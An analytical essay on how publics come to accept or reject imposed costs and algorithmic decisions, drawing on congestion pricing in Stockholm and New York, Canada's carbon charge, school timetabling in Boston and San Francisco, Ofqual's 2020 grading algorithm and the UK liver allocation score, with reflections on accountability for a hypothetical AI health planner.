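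### Chosen risks and imposed risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk a society will accept by looking at the risks it already lived with. For activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity, he estimated both the deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit, which he based on what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He concluded that for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also thought that the accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

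These numbers have not held up well. Researchers who reanalyzed Starr's data in 1975 found that the results depended heavily on their method of analysis. Starr also assumes that people accept any risk they live with, but they may not know about it or may have no alternative. For the same reasons, a lack of protest near a closed hospital does not prove that residents accept the closure.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarised psychologists' surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they were. Two factors explained most of the differences between hazards. *Dread* is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary or unfairly shared. *Unfamiliarity* is high when it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they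 wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely than the public's did.

These results have held up better. Almost forty years after the first survey in 1978, researchers repeated it with a diverse group of US residents and found that the ranking of hazards had barely changed. Dread had become more important, and it depended more than before on whether a risk was voluntary and controllable. Starr's basic idea has therefore held up, but not his factor of a thousand.

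A city's AI health planner would probably score high on both factors. It is new, residents cannot see how it works or control it, and it distributes risks unequally. Five extra deaths a year caused by its decision may well alarm people more than five deaths in a district that never had a hospital. Publishing better mortality figures would not change these qualities.

### Stockholm changes its mind

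Stockholm's congestion charge is one of the best-documented cases of people coming to support a cost they had opposed. In 2002 the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls before the next election. The Green party then demanded a trial of congestion charges in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the Social Democrats agreed. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent.

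The city then switched the charge off, and traffic "almost rebounded", according to TransportXtra. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent of the city's voters backed the charge. The parties that had opposed it won the elections on the same day, but they had promised to respect the result and brought the charge back in 2007.

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked how people would vote in a referendum on the city's congestion charge. Eliasson, a transport researcher, helped design the scheme. The percentages exclude people who answered "don't know".

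| Survey | Stage of the charge | Would vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

People's beliefs about the benefits of Stockholm's congestion charge changed too little to explain the rise in support for it. This weakens the explanation, favoured by many commentators, that people changed their minds because they saw the queues shrink. *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) called the noticeable gains in travel time pivotal. People who believed in the benefits were indeed much more supportive at any given time than those who did not. But in the later comparison of the surveys, the share of people who thought that the charge reduced congestion rose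 only a little in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support was 24 points higher. Even among people who said the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

Support may have risen because the losses were smaller than people had feared. Before the trial, people expected overcrowded trains and jams on the ring roads, but neither happened. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from a low of 15 per cent to 53 per cent. Many had adapted almost without noticing. Their own accounts implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 per cent, but private trips had actually fallen by about 30 per cent. However, support rose by almost as much among people who did not own a car and so had little to fear from the charge.

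Getting used to the charge fits the evidence better, because it could affect everyone. People in Helsinki and Lyon had similar views to Stockholmers on the environment and other relevant matters, but they felt about congestion charges roughly as Stockholmers had before the trial. Eliasson suggests that people may resist first the introduction of a charge and later its removal. But the charge had been off for more than a month when Stockholm voted, so a preference for the status quo should have reduced support for it. The trial may have made the charge seem normal, or the returning traffic may have reminded people why they had it.

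Support rose by another 12 points between April 2006 and December 2007, although beliefs about the benefits stayed the same. Meanwhile, the referendum made up for the broken promise, and the charge's former opponents took it over and agreed to spend the revenue on a new motorway around the city, as part of a transport package worth about €10 billion. Eliasson thinks motorists took this to mean that driving was acceptable, and that it turned a moral quarrel into a technical question. He admits that this account is partly speculative. Because the vote, the motorway deal and growing familiarity came at about the same time, the surveys cannot separate their effects.

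The share of newspaper articles in favour of the charge also rose, from 3 to 42 per cent, though journalists may have been responding to public opinion as much as shaping it.

The referendum result also depended on who could vote. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and across all the votes combined, a majority opposed the charge. But only municipalities where opponents were already ahead held these votes. The city was also not simply charging its neighbours, because residents inside the boundary paid more on average than those outside it and gained less time.

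Many people did not remember that their opinion had changed. In the 2006 survey, 29 per cent of voters both intended to vote yes and said they had become more positive that year. A year later, only 13 per cent remembered becoming more positive during 2006. Researchers may therefore miss much of the change if they ask people whether they have come to accept something, so they need surveys from before and after.

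Acceptance can also weaken after it grows. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support rose at first in Stockholm and in Gothenburg, which introduced its charge in 2013, then fell slightly after the cities revised their systems.

Edinburgh held its vote before drivers had tried a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* concludes that people should experience a charge before voting on it. The organisation campaigns for cleaner transport, and the two cities differed in many other ways, but the conclusion fits Stockholm's surveys. If Stockholm had voted in 2005, when support was 34 per cent, it would almost certainly have rejected the charge too.

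### New York's smaller shift

New York introduced congestion pricing without a trial or a referendum. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the plan in 2024. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes how she then revived it at a lower price and became its most visible champion. Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at busy times.

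Siena College (2024) polled voters across the state the month before the toll began and again several times in 2025. The results for the city and its suburbs come from Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) and NY1 (2025).

| Poll | Voters | For the toll | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Whole state | 29% | 51% |
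| March 2025 | Whole state | 33% | 40% |
| March 2025 | New York City | 42% | 35% |
| March 2025 | Downstate suburbs | 30% | 48% |
| May 2025 | Whole state | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | Whole state | 37% | 44% |

Opposition fell after the toll began, but part of the drop may come from a change in the poll question. In December the pollsters asked whether voters supported bringing back the plan. From March they asked whether the toll should remain or be eliminated, which presents it as the status quo. The seven-point lead in the city could also be due to chance, because only 312 of the 806 people in the March poll lived there (Newsmax, 2025). Statewide support did not keep climbing as it had in Stockholm, and the margin against the toll was slightly wider in June than in May (Siena College, 2025).

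New York's benefits were also less dramatic. Official figures reported in amNewYork's *Congestion pricing* show that 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and weekday car speeds rose by 4 per cent. *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler, 2026), a newsletter by a supporter, cites a research paper that puts the speed gain at 11 per cent. The toll also raised more than $550 million for public transport, according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* (2026), but new signals and lifts take years to build.

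City voters were closer to these benefits than suburban voters and liked the toll more, which fits the visible-benefits explanation. In early February, after a month of tolling, a poll published by the Partnership for New York City (2025), a business group that backs the toll, found that Manhattan residents supported it by 57 to 36 per cent. But many Manhattan residents do not drive to work, so they may have supported the toll because it cost them less. The Siena polls did not include New Jersey drivers, who pay the toll but cannot vote in New York.

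Polls about tolls are easy to misread, because people who say they would not pay a toll don't necessarily oppose it. In June 2026, 69 per cent of 500 Massachusetts voters said that they would not pay to drive into central Boston, even with less traffic. A newspaper called this a blow to the idea of a charge. Streetsblog Massachusetts, which campaigns for public transport, rightly replied that people who already take the train would also say no, whatever they thought of the policy. The charge would also be reducing traffic, as intended, if half the drivers who refused to pay stayed at home.

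The state has kept the toll despite attempts to end it. In 2025 President Trump's transport department ordered New York several times to end the toll, and the transit authority went to court to keep it. In October 2026 a suburban member of Congress was still calling it a cash grab (Komanoff, 2026, *Rep. Lawler Calls Congestion Pricing 'A Cash Grab'*). Even so, each month that the cameras stay on is fairly good evidence of acceptance in the sense that matters most here, because the governor could switch them off but has kept them on.

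### A rebate that did not save a tax

Canada's consumer carbon charge failed even though it lasted longer than Stockholm's trial and paid people back. From 2019 the federal government charged for fossil fuels in provinces that had no equivalent policy, and returned about 90 per cent of the money to households. The payment depended on household size, not fuel use, so households that burned less than average tended to gain.

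Politicians disagreed about who gained overall. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent analyst, estimated that most households received more in rebates than they paid because of the charge. A second estimate also counted the effect of a slower economy on wages and investment income, and found that by 2030 the average household would lose money in most of the provinces concerned. For example, a household that pays $700 in carbon charges and receives a $900 rebate is $200 ahead, but if slower growth also reduces its income by $400, it is $200 behind. The government quoted the first kind of estimate and the opposition quoted the second.

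In 2024 the Budget Officer admitted that the broader estimate had wrongly included the effects of a separate carbon price on industry, and the corrected losses were smaller. Critics objected that the estimate left out the benefits of a more stable climate. Few voters could have checked the estimate or the objections to it. They saw the price of petrol every week, while the rebate arrived a few times a year as a bank deposit that many overlooked or underestimated. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, a few weeks before a general election.

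This fits poorly with the idea that people simply get used to a cost, since Canadians had six years to do so. But the charge rose every April, from $20 to $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so people faced a new loss each year. Unlike the residents of Stockholm, Canadians also could not see for themselves that the policy was working. Opposition may also have had less to do with the amount charged than with distrust of politicians. In *Public opinion about climate policies*, Fairbrother (2022) reviewed studies of attitudes to carbon taxes and concluded that people oppose them largely for this reason, although careful design and explanation can reduce their doubts somewhat.

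### Payment that made things worse

Paying people to accept a burden can even make them less willing to accept it. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) begins with Richard Titmuss's claim that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow had assumed that payment simply adds to people's existing altruism. If that were true, anyone willing to bear a burden for nothing should also be willing to bear it for money.

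In 1993 the two researchers surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village where the authorities were considering a store for nuclear waste, and 50.8 per cent said they would accept it. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid each resident several thousand dollars a year. Support fell to 24.6 per cent. When the researchers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

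Unlike the families who would not sell their parents' graves, many of the Swiss residents had agreed to the burden before anybody mentioned money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment "crowds out" civic duty, so that people stop seeing the site as a service to the country and start seeing it as a bad deal. The residents may also have taken the offer as a sign of danger, or not wanted to look as if they could be bought. People may be more willing to accept a payment when it is real, but the offers with and without payment were both hypothetical, so this cannot easily explain the gap between the responses. Voters in the canton rejected the site in 1995 and again in 2002.

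Other ways of choosing a site may be more acceptable. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, found that people accept a lottery for siting nuclear waste only if every option is efficient. A government could therefore draw lots among five valleys that geologists had judged suitable, but not among all the valleys in the country. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, adds that the chance to decide issues directly in referendums tends to strengthen civic virtue in Switzerland.

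### Golden Rice and the courts

Golden Rice, a technology with a humanitarian purpose, met resistance in the Philippines even though nobody had to buy it. The rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. Protesters destroyed a field trial in 2013, but in 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace went to court, arguing that its safety was uncertain and that it could contaminate other crops. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit.

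Supporters of Golden Rice blame its opponents for needless deaths. The opponents answer that a more varied diet would treat vitamin A deficiency without making poor farmers depend on a new seed. Slovic's research helps explain why the rice's benefits did not settle the dispute. Genetic modification is new, its feared effects are delayed and invisible, and a farmer whose field lies next to a plot of Golden Rice has not chosen the risk of contamination.

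The case is weaker evidence of what most Filipinos would have accepted, because a court stopped the rice at the request of organised groups before most farmers and parents could accept or refuse it. The children who stood to gain most had no comparable organisation. An AI planner could meet the same obstacle, because a small group with a good lawyer may be able to stop a policy that the majority would have quietly tolerated.

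### Fairness, effectiveness and personal cost

These cases differ in too many ways to show on their own which conditions matter most. A 2022 meta-analysis calculated how strongly 15 factors correlate with support for climate taxes and laws, using 89 datasets that covered 119,465 participants in 33 countries.

| What people believed or felt | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| The policy shares costs and benefits fairly | 0.73 |
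| The policy is fair (all measures) | 0.65 |
| The policy is effective | 0.54 |
| Climate change is a worry | 0.48 |
| Institutions deserve trust | 0.23 |
| The policy is fair "for me" | 0.17 |

Squaring each factor's correlation with support gives the share of the variation in support that it can account for on its own: about 53 per cent for a fair distribution, 29 per cent for effectiveness, and only 3 per cent for fairness to oneself. Income had almost no connection with support, and knowing more about climate change had only a weak one (0.14). The researchers did not measure personal cost directly, and their closest measure was fairness to oneself.

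People still care what a policy costs them. In Stockholm, drivers who often paid the charge were always less supportive than people without a car. Eliasson cites research showing that people who expect to lose from a road charge also rate it as less effective and less fair. Some of the 0.73 correlation may therefore reflect self-interest, which people find easier to express as a complaint about fairness. The correlation also cannot show whether people support policies because they seem fair or call them fair because they already support them. Nearly two-thirds of the data came from Europe, with one study each from Africa and India and none from South America.

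Trust in the institutions that carry out policies, such as courts and public administrations, was more strongly linked to support (0.43) than trust in politicians and parties was (0.21). This could help an AI planner if people saw it as part of the administration, but they may equally see it as a tool of whichever party bought it.

Most of the fairness research in the meta-analysis concerns who gets what. Many other studies have looked at procedural fairness and found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a hearing and the authorities treated them with respect. More recent experiments by the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues suggest that this effect is real but limited, because people's willingness to accept a decision depended much more on whether it went their way. A good hearing might persuade a few residents to accept losing their hospital,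 but most of those who wanted to keep it would still object.

### What would change with an AI in charge

Stockholm's trial worked partly because its effects appeared within days. The hospital planner's effects would be much harder to detect. Over six months, it predicts 12.5 fewer deaths in the rest of the city and 2.5 more in the district. If about 9,000 of the city's million residents die each year, about 4,500 would die in six months anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 67 in either direction. The trial would therefore end without showing whether the planner was right. Meanwhile, the district's residents would see a locked door every day, but people spared a stroke would not know it.

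A trial is also worth little unless it can be reversed. Stockholm only had to switch off its cameras, and Canada only had to set a rate to zero. To keep the hospital closure reversible, the city could keep the staff and equipment ready for a year. But if that used up half of the savings, and lives saved rise in proportion to spending, about twelve of the twenty-five lives would not be saved that year. A system that only counted lives would close the hospital permanently on the first day, so the council would have to insist on the delay and defend the additional deaths.

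Stockholm introduced a charge to reduce driving, and its politicians spent the money on a motorway. That concession may have done as much for acceptance as the shorter queues. An AI that pursued one altruistic objective would fund such a motorway only if its designers let it treat public support as worth paying for. It would then also have a reason to buy off whichever group could make the most trouble, and that might not be a small, poor district.

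Support rose after Stockholm's trial. If people reliably change their minds in this way, a planner might decide to ignore their objections and wait. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose policies because voters will like them later. He quotes the researcher Karin Brundell-Freij, who worries that planners could treat changeable preferences as a mandate to shape them. An AI that could accurately predict changes of opinion would constantly have a reason to ignore objections, but Canada's experience suggests that it would sometimes be wrong.

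Human governments that wait for opinion to change risk being voted out first. Carney dropped the carbon charge with an election coming, and the Social Democrats lost power in Stockholm on the day the congestion charge won its referendum. This risk can end useful policies, but it also gives politicians a reason to find out what people will accept and to change course when they are wrong. An AI planner does not stand for election, and the councillors who appointed it could tell voters that the closure was the system's decision. Residents might then replace the whole council and still find the same planner running the health budget. Stockholm's separate ballot on the charge suggests a solution, since people there could reject the party and keep its policy. A city could likewise ask residents every few years whether to keep the planner, on a separate ballot from the council election.

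## Algorithms that allocated public goods: schools, exams and organs

Planners designed Stockholm's congestion charge, and politicians had to defend it. Public bodies have also used algorithms to work out who should get a later school start, a higher exam grade or a donated liver. Officials chose the algorithms' aims, but nobody picked the losers one by one, and people often learned they had lost out only from the results.

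School timetables give the best comparison. Boston used an algorithm to plan a new school timetable in 2017 and abandoned the plan after 16 days. San Francisco changed its timetable in 2021, with help from two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's, and kept the new one.

### Boston's sixteen days

Boston's 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 in the morning so that a bus could deliver one school's pupils and then collect the next school's. Parents and staff mostly wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but giving every school that time would have been extremely expensive. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 73 per cent of secondary pupils started at 8:00 or earlier, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils did not get out until after 4:00, and some had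 to walk home in the dark.

The district held a competition to find a better system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, then worked with the district on start times. Their algorithm searched for a timetable that would let teenagers start later, send young children home earlier and share the desirable start times more equally between racial groups, without raising the bus budget. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017), a district official put the number of possible timetables at 1.8 octodecillion. That is about 3^120, the number of ways to give each of 120 schools one of three start times.

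The district chose a timetable that was a large improvement by its own measures. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8:00 would rise from 27 to 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. The Boston School Committee, which governs the schools, approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017, and families saw the new times the following evening.

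Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new times. Seventeen would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. One school for children with and without disabilities would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. A three-year-old there had chronic lung disease and a feeding tube, and her family already needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children, so parents could not understand why this school's start time was changing. Another school would finish at 1:55 instead of 4:10, leaving working parents to find more than two extra hours of care.

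An algorithm can produce such extreme changes if its objective does not penalise them enough. If it minimises the total minutes of change, it will count one school moving by 120 minutes the same as four schools moving by 30. If it squares the minutes before adding them, the one large move scores 14,400 and the four small ones score 3,600 altogether, so it will favour the four small ones. Ito notes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the MIT team could have added constraints to rule out some of the worst cases. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, wanted no school to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Either restriction would have left the algorithm fewer ways to free buses for the schools that stood to gain.

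By the first Sunday, more than 4,500 people had signed a petition against the plan, and nearly 9,000 eventually did. On 13 December, about 200 opponents attended a School Committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". More than 80 people signed up to complain, according to WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). Wu and four other councillors asked the district to reconsider, and she threatened to vote against its budget. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, paused the plan and then dropped it on 22 December. He told families that the plan had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended, GBH reported.

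### Who objected, and to what

Ito had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the plan, but a photograph of the protesters, which the MIT researchers later showed him, helped to change his mind. Nearly all of the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the public school population. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two other groups also opposed the plan in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, so the opposition did not come only from privileged families.

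Both sides had figures on fairness. Under the old timetable, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have done so. This would have closed the gap but made early starts more common in every group, including those that already had the most.

The law professor Ellen Goodman gives a more favourable picture in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. She reports that about 54 per cent of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the old timetable, only 39 per cent of white pupils, the best-served group, started in that hour. Both accounts can be right, because Goodman's figures appear to cover pupils of all ages, while the civil rights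 groups counted only elementary pupils. Teenagers would have gained good times, but many younger children would have lost them. The groups found that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, would have started before 8:00 or after 9:00.

The groups also argued that the same change in hours can burden some families more than others. Parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so they would find it harder to meet a child at 1:55 or pay somebody else to. After-school care for two children at one Boston YMCA cost more than $700 a month, which was a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line but about 7 per cent for a family earning five times as much. An algorithm that compares start times does not account for this difference. One that measured welfare might have chosen another timetable. Part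 of the protest was therefore an objection to a poor measure of the public good, rather than a refusal to make sacrifices for it.

In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, issued after the district delayed the changes, the groups repeated their support for the main aim of later high school starts and asked for less disruption to after-school activities. Many of the protesting parents also told WBUR that they supported the change for teenagers but did not see why start times at their own children's schools had to change so much.

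Ito thinks that if people had understood the algorithm's aims, they would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall, although he is unsure whether privileged families would have given up their favourable start times voluntarily. Goodman thinks it possible that too many families would have found the changes unacceptable however well anyone explained them. The parents who supported later start times for high schools already understood much of the case for the plan, which supports her explanation. According to K-12 Dive, Bertsimas similarly said that people struggle to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children.

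Some parents and pupils objected to the algorithm itself, complaining in the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* that officials had "resorted to an MIT algorithm" without enough transparency. But the district had not turned against algorithms in general, since it kept the team's bus routing plan, which eliminated about 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It dropped the new start times, giving up as much as $15 million in savings, because they imposed losses that particular families could see.

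### San Francisco tries again

In December 2020, the San Francisco school district's chief of operations asked Delarue for help. A California law gave the district until July 2022 to start middle schools no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. Its schools started at 18 or 19 different times, which made it hard to share buses.

According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the algorithm took about 30 minutes to produce a timetable in Boston. For San Francisco, the researchers used a simpler estimate of transport costs, which cut this to tens of seconds. They narrowed more than a septillion possibilities to a few thousand that would not cost too much, and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the conditions they wanted, and the tool gave them the best timetables that met them.

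The researchers looked for timetables that were good enough rather than the best one. If, for example, the cheapest timetable costs $20 million a year and officials are willing to spend 5 per cent more, they can choose any timetable that costs up to $21 million, which lets them protect a vulnerable school or avoid a very early start. San Francisco's officials used some of this flexibility to align finishing times at neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could train together.

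The district chose its timetable by April 2021 and introduced it that August, with every school starting at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district forecast savings of about $3 million a year (SFUSD, 2021), and the researchers later estimated them at nearly $5.5 million. They also report that most of the parents and staff who answered a 2022 survey approved of the changes.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) attributes the different outcomes to participation. It argues that Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded, while San Francisco's tools let principals, parents, administrators and transport staff explore the options themselves. Martin helped design both timetables, so he knows the cases well but also has a reason to credit the tools.

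### Participation and its rivals

The two cities differed in many other ways.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 105 of 125 (84%) | 79 of 127 (62%) |
| Largest changes | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Notice to families | About nine months | About twelve weeks |
| Legal duty to change | None | State law for middle and high schools |
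| Previous routine | In use | Interrupted by the pandemic for over a year |
| Who could explore options | Researchers working with the district | Officials, using the spreadsheet |

Boston had held 17 community meetings, by Goodman's count, and with other outreach had reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff. Families had discussed the aims, but they could not try out the model or see what it would do to their own school until the committee had voted.

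It is less clear how much San Francisco's families took part. The 2026 paper includes parents among those who used the tools, but *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the main study by Delarue, Lian and Martin, says in its summary that the system let policymakers explore solutions. INFORMS's press release, *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), also refers to district leaders. San Francisco gave the people in charge more opportunity to test alternatives themselves, but Boston may well have given the public more of a hearing.

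The second kind could still prevent a revolt. Officials who have tried dozens of timetables know which schools each one would hurt, and they can reject a plan before any parent sees it. They can also explain why a seemingly obvious improvement would not work. In Boston, trying another timetable required a new request to the researchers and another half-hour run, which made it harder for officials to learn by trial and error.

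State law also made the change easier to defend, because San Francisco could not keep its old high school times beyond 2022, whatever parents thought. The law did not cover elementary schools, whose parents had led the opposition in Boston, but it affected them indirectly, because if older pupils start later, the buses have to carry some younger ones earlier. The law also weakens the evidence that people accepted the change, since the district would have broken it by reversing part of the timetable.

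The pandemic may have helped San Francisco by giving it what Delarue calls a clean slate, since families had not used their old school routines for more than a year. But the interruption was not enough on its own to make parents accept a new timetable, because other cities that changed their start times around then still met resistance. Chalkbeat's *Philadelphia school officials face community questions over school start time upheaval* reports that parents, principals and teachers objected at once to new times that officials blamed on a shortage of bus drivers. Atlanta altered its plan after an outcry over early high school starts, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Denver went ahead despite complaints, according to Chalkbeat's *Denver is standardizing school start times to improve bus service*.

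San Francisco's smaller losses probably mattered at least as much as participation. There, 48 schools kept their start times and nine more moved by less than ten minutes. Before the pandemic the schools had opened between 7:40 and 9:30, so under the new system none could have moved by as much as two hours, which Boston had asked 22 schools to do. San Francisco's families got much shorter notice than Boston's, so better preparation is unlikely to explain their calmer response.

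These explanations overlap, because officials may have used the tool to keep the changes small, and two cities are too few to show how much each cause contributed. Researchers would need to compare cities that made equally large changes but differed in whether officials or families could explore the alternatives.

### A majority that approved

The San Francisco survey measures later endorsement, because people answered it after living with the timetable for about eight months. The district sent it only to families and staff at elementary and K-8 schools, which teach children up to about 14, according to SFUSD (2022). The contact for questions about research ethics was the review board at Northwestern University, where Martin works. The main evidence that people approved therefore comes from a survey in which the timetable's designers were involved.

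The press release describes a survey of nearly 28,000 families and staff. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of the data, counts 6,304 responses. The larger figure may be the number of people who received the survey, in which case a little under a quarter replied. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the neutral score of 3, and changed little when the student adjusted the sample to match the district's population.

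Satisfaction depended heavily on whether people got what they wanted.

| New start time was the respondent's | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these groups include nearly everyone who answered, the overall average of 3.26 implies that between 39 and 63 per cent of them got their first choice. Those who did not were dissatisfied on average, however sensible the process. This fits the research on procedural fairness, in which a fair hearing mattered less than a favourable outcome. San Francisco may have won its majority mainly by finding a timetable that gave many people their preferred start time.

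Interactive tools can help with that. Drossman and colleagues tested a newer version in which officials would describe what they want to an AI in ordinary language. The test used a smaller problem, with ten schools and 59,049 possible timetables, and language models played principals, parents and other stakeholders with hidden preferences. In nearly 3,500 simulated conversations, the AI found the best timetable for its simulated stakeholder 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent after a single exchange. Knowing what each person wants does not settle which timetable to choose when their preferences conflict.

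### Grades for exams that nobody sat

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award A-level grades without exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Universities use these grades to select students. Teachers submitted grades and rankings for their pupils in every subject, but the grades were generous. About 38 per cent were A or A*, the top two, compared with about 25 per cent the year before. Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in other years, so that earlier and later pupils would not lose out.

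For larger classes, its algorithm set the teachers' grades aside and calculated the share of pupils who should receive each grade:

share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade in the subject. Based on earlier exam results, *q* is the predicted share for this year's pupils and *p* is the predicted share for those former pupils. *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results are available. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's former pupils got an A* in history, and the predictions are 12 per cent for this year's class and 8 per cent for the former pupils. If everyone's earlier results are available, the algorithm gives an A* to 14 per cent of the class, starting with the pupil whom the teachers ranked first. An outstanding pupil at a school with no recent A* grades had very little chance of getting one.

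Ofqual published the results on 13 August, and 39 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers had recommended. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more classes of that size. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 2 points at non-selective state schools. Pupils protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government withdrew the algorithm's results. Pupils then received their teachers' grades unless the algorithm's were higher.

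The algorithm awarded slightly more top grades than in 2019, so pupils as a group had not done worse than the year before. But each pupil compared her result with the grade her teachers had given her, and a university place could depend on the difference. The people who would gain from stable grades were mostly past and future pupils, who had no reason to demonstrate. Ofqual had consulted the public that spring and received more than 12,000 responses, which broadly supported its approach. As in Boston, people had been able to discuss the principles before they knew how they would be affected.

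Better prediction would have helped some of these pupils but not answered every complaint. A pupil who does badly in an exam has at least had the chance to sit it. In 2020, pupils could be marked down partly because of how earlier pupils at their school had done. Someone can agree that the algorithm keeps national standards steady and still think that a pupil's grade should reflect her own work.

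### Five years of life

The United Kingdom's liver-allocation score has lasted much longer, even though patients who lose out may die. Since March 2018, the National Health Service (NHS) has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adults across the country are offered many of the livers from deceased donors. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with the liver than without it. The liver is normally offered first to the patient with the highest score.

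The aim is to gain as many years of life as possible from each liver, which is close to an altruistic objective. But the score counts only the first five years, and this can reverse the order of two patients. In the invented example below, an older patient is sicker now, while a younger one could live for decades after a transplant.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Expected life without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
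| Expected life with a transplant | 12 years | 40 years |
| Full gain | 11 years | 37 years |
| Gain within five years | 4 years | 2 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than three times as many years. One reason for the limit is that longer predictions are less reliable, but it most disadvantages people with the longest potential lives. A system that maximised the full gain would favour the young, and the older patient could die within a year. Both versions aim to prolong life, so people who agree on that aim can still disagree about which patient should go first.

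*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) reports that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, evened out death rates across age groups and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. In the study, older patients received higher scores than younger ones with similarly severe liver disease. As of late 2024, the NHS was still using the score with its five-year limit, while NHS advisers reviewed how the score worked.

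This long survival is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. Patients on the list are ill and scattered, and few can tell whether a different formula would have given them a liver. They also cannot easily refuse the system, because they can get a donated liver only through it. Still, doctors would have to choose between patients even without the score, because there are too few livers for everyone. People may tolerate an algorithm more readily when it allocates something already scarce than when it closes a hospital or changes a school's opening time.

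### What the law forbids whatever the result

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies even if an organisation proves that its system makes fewer mistakes than a person.

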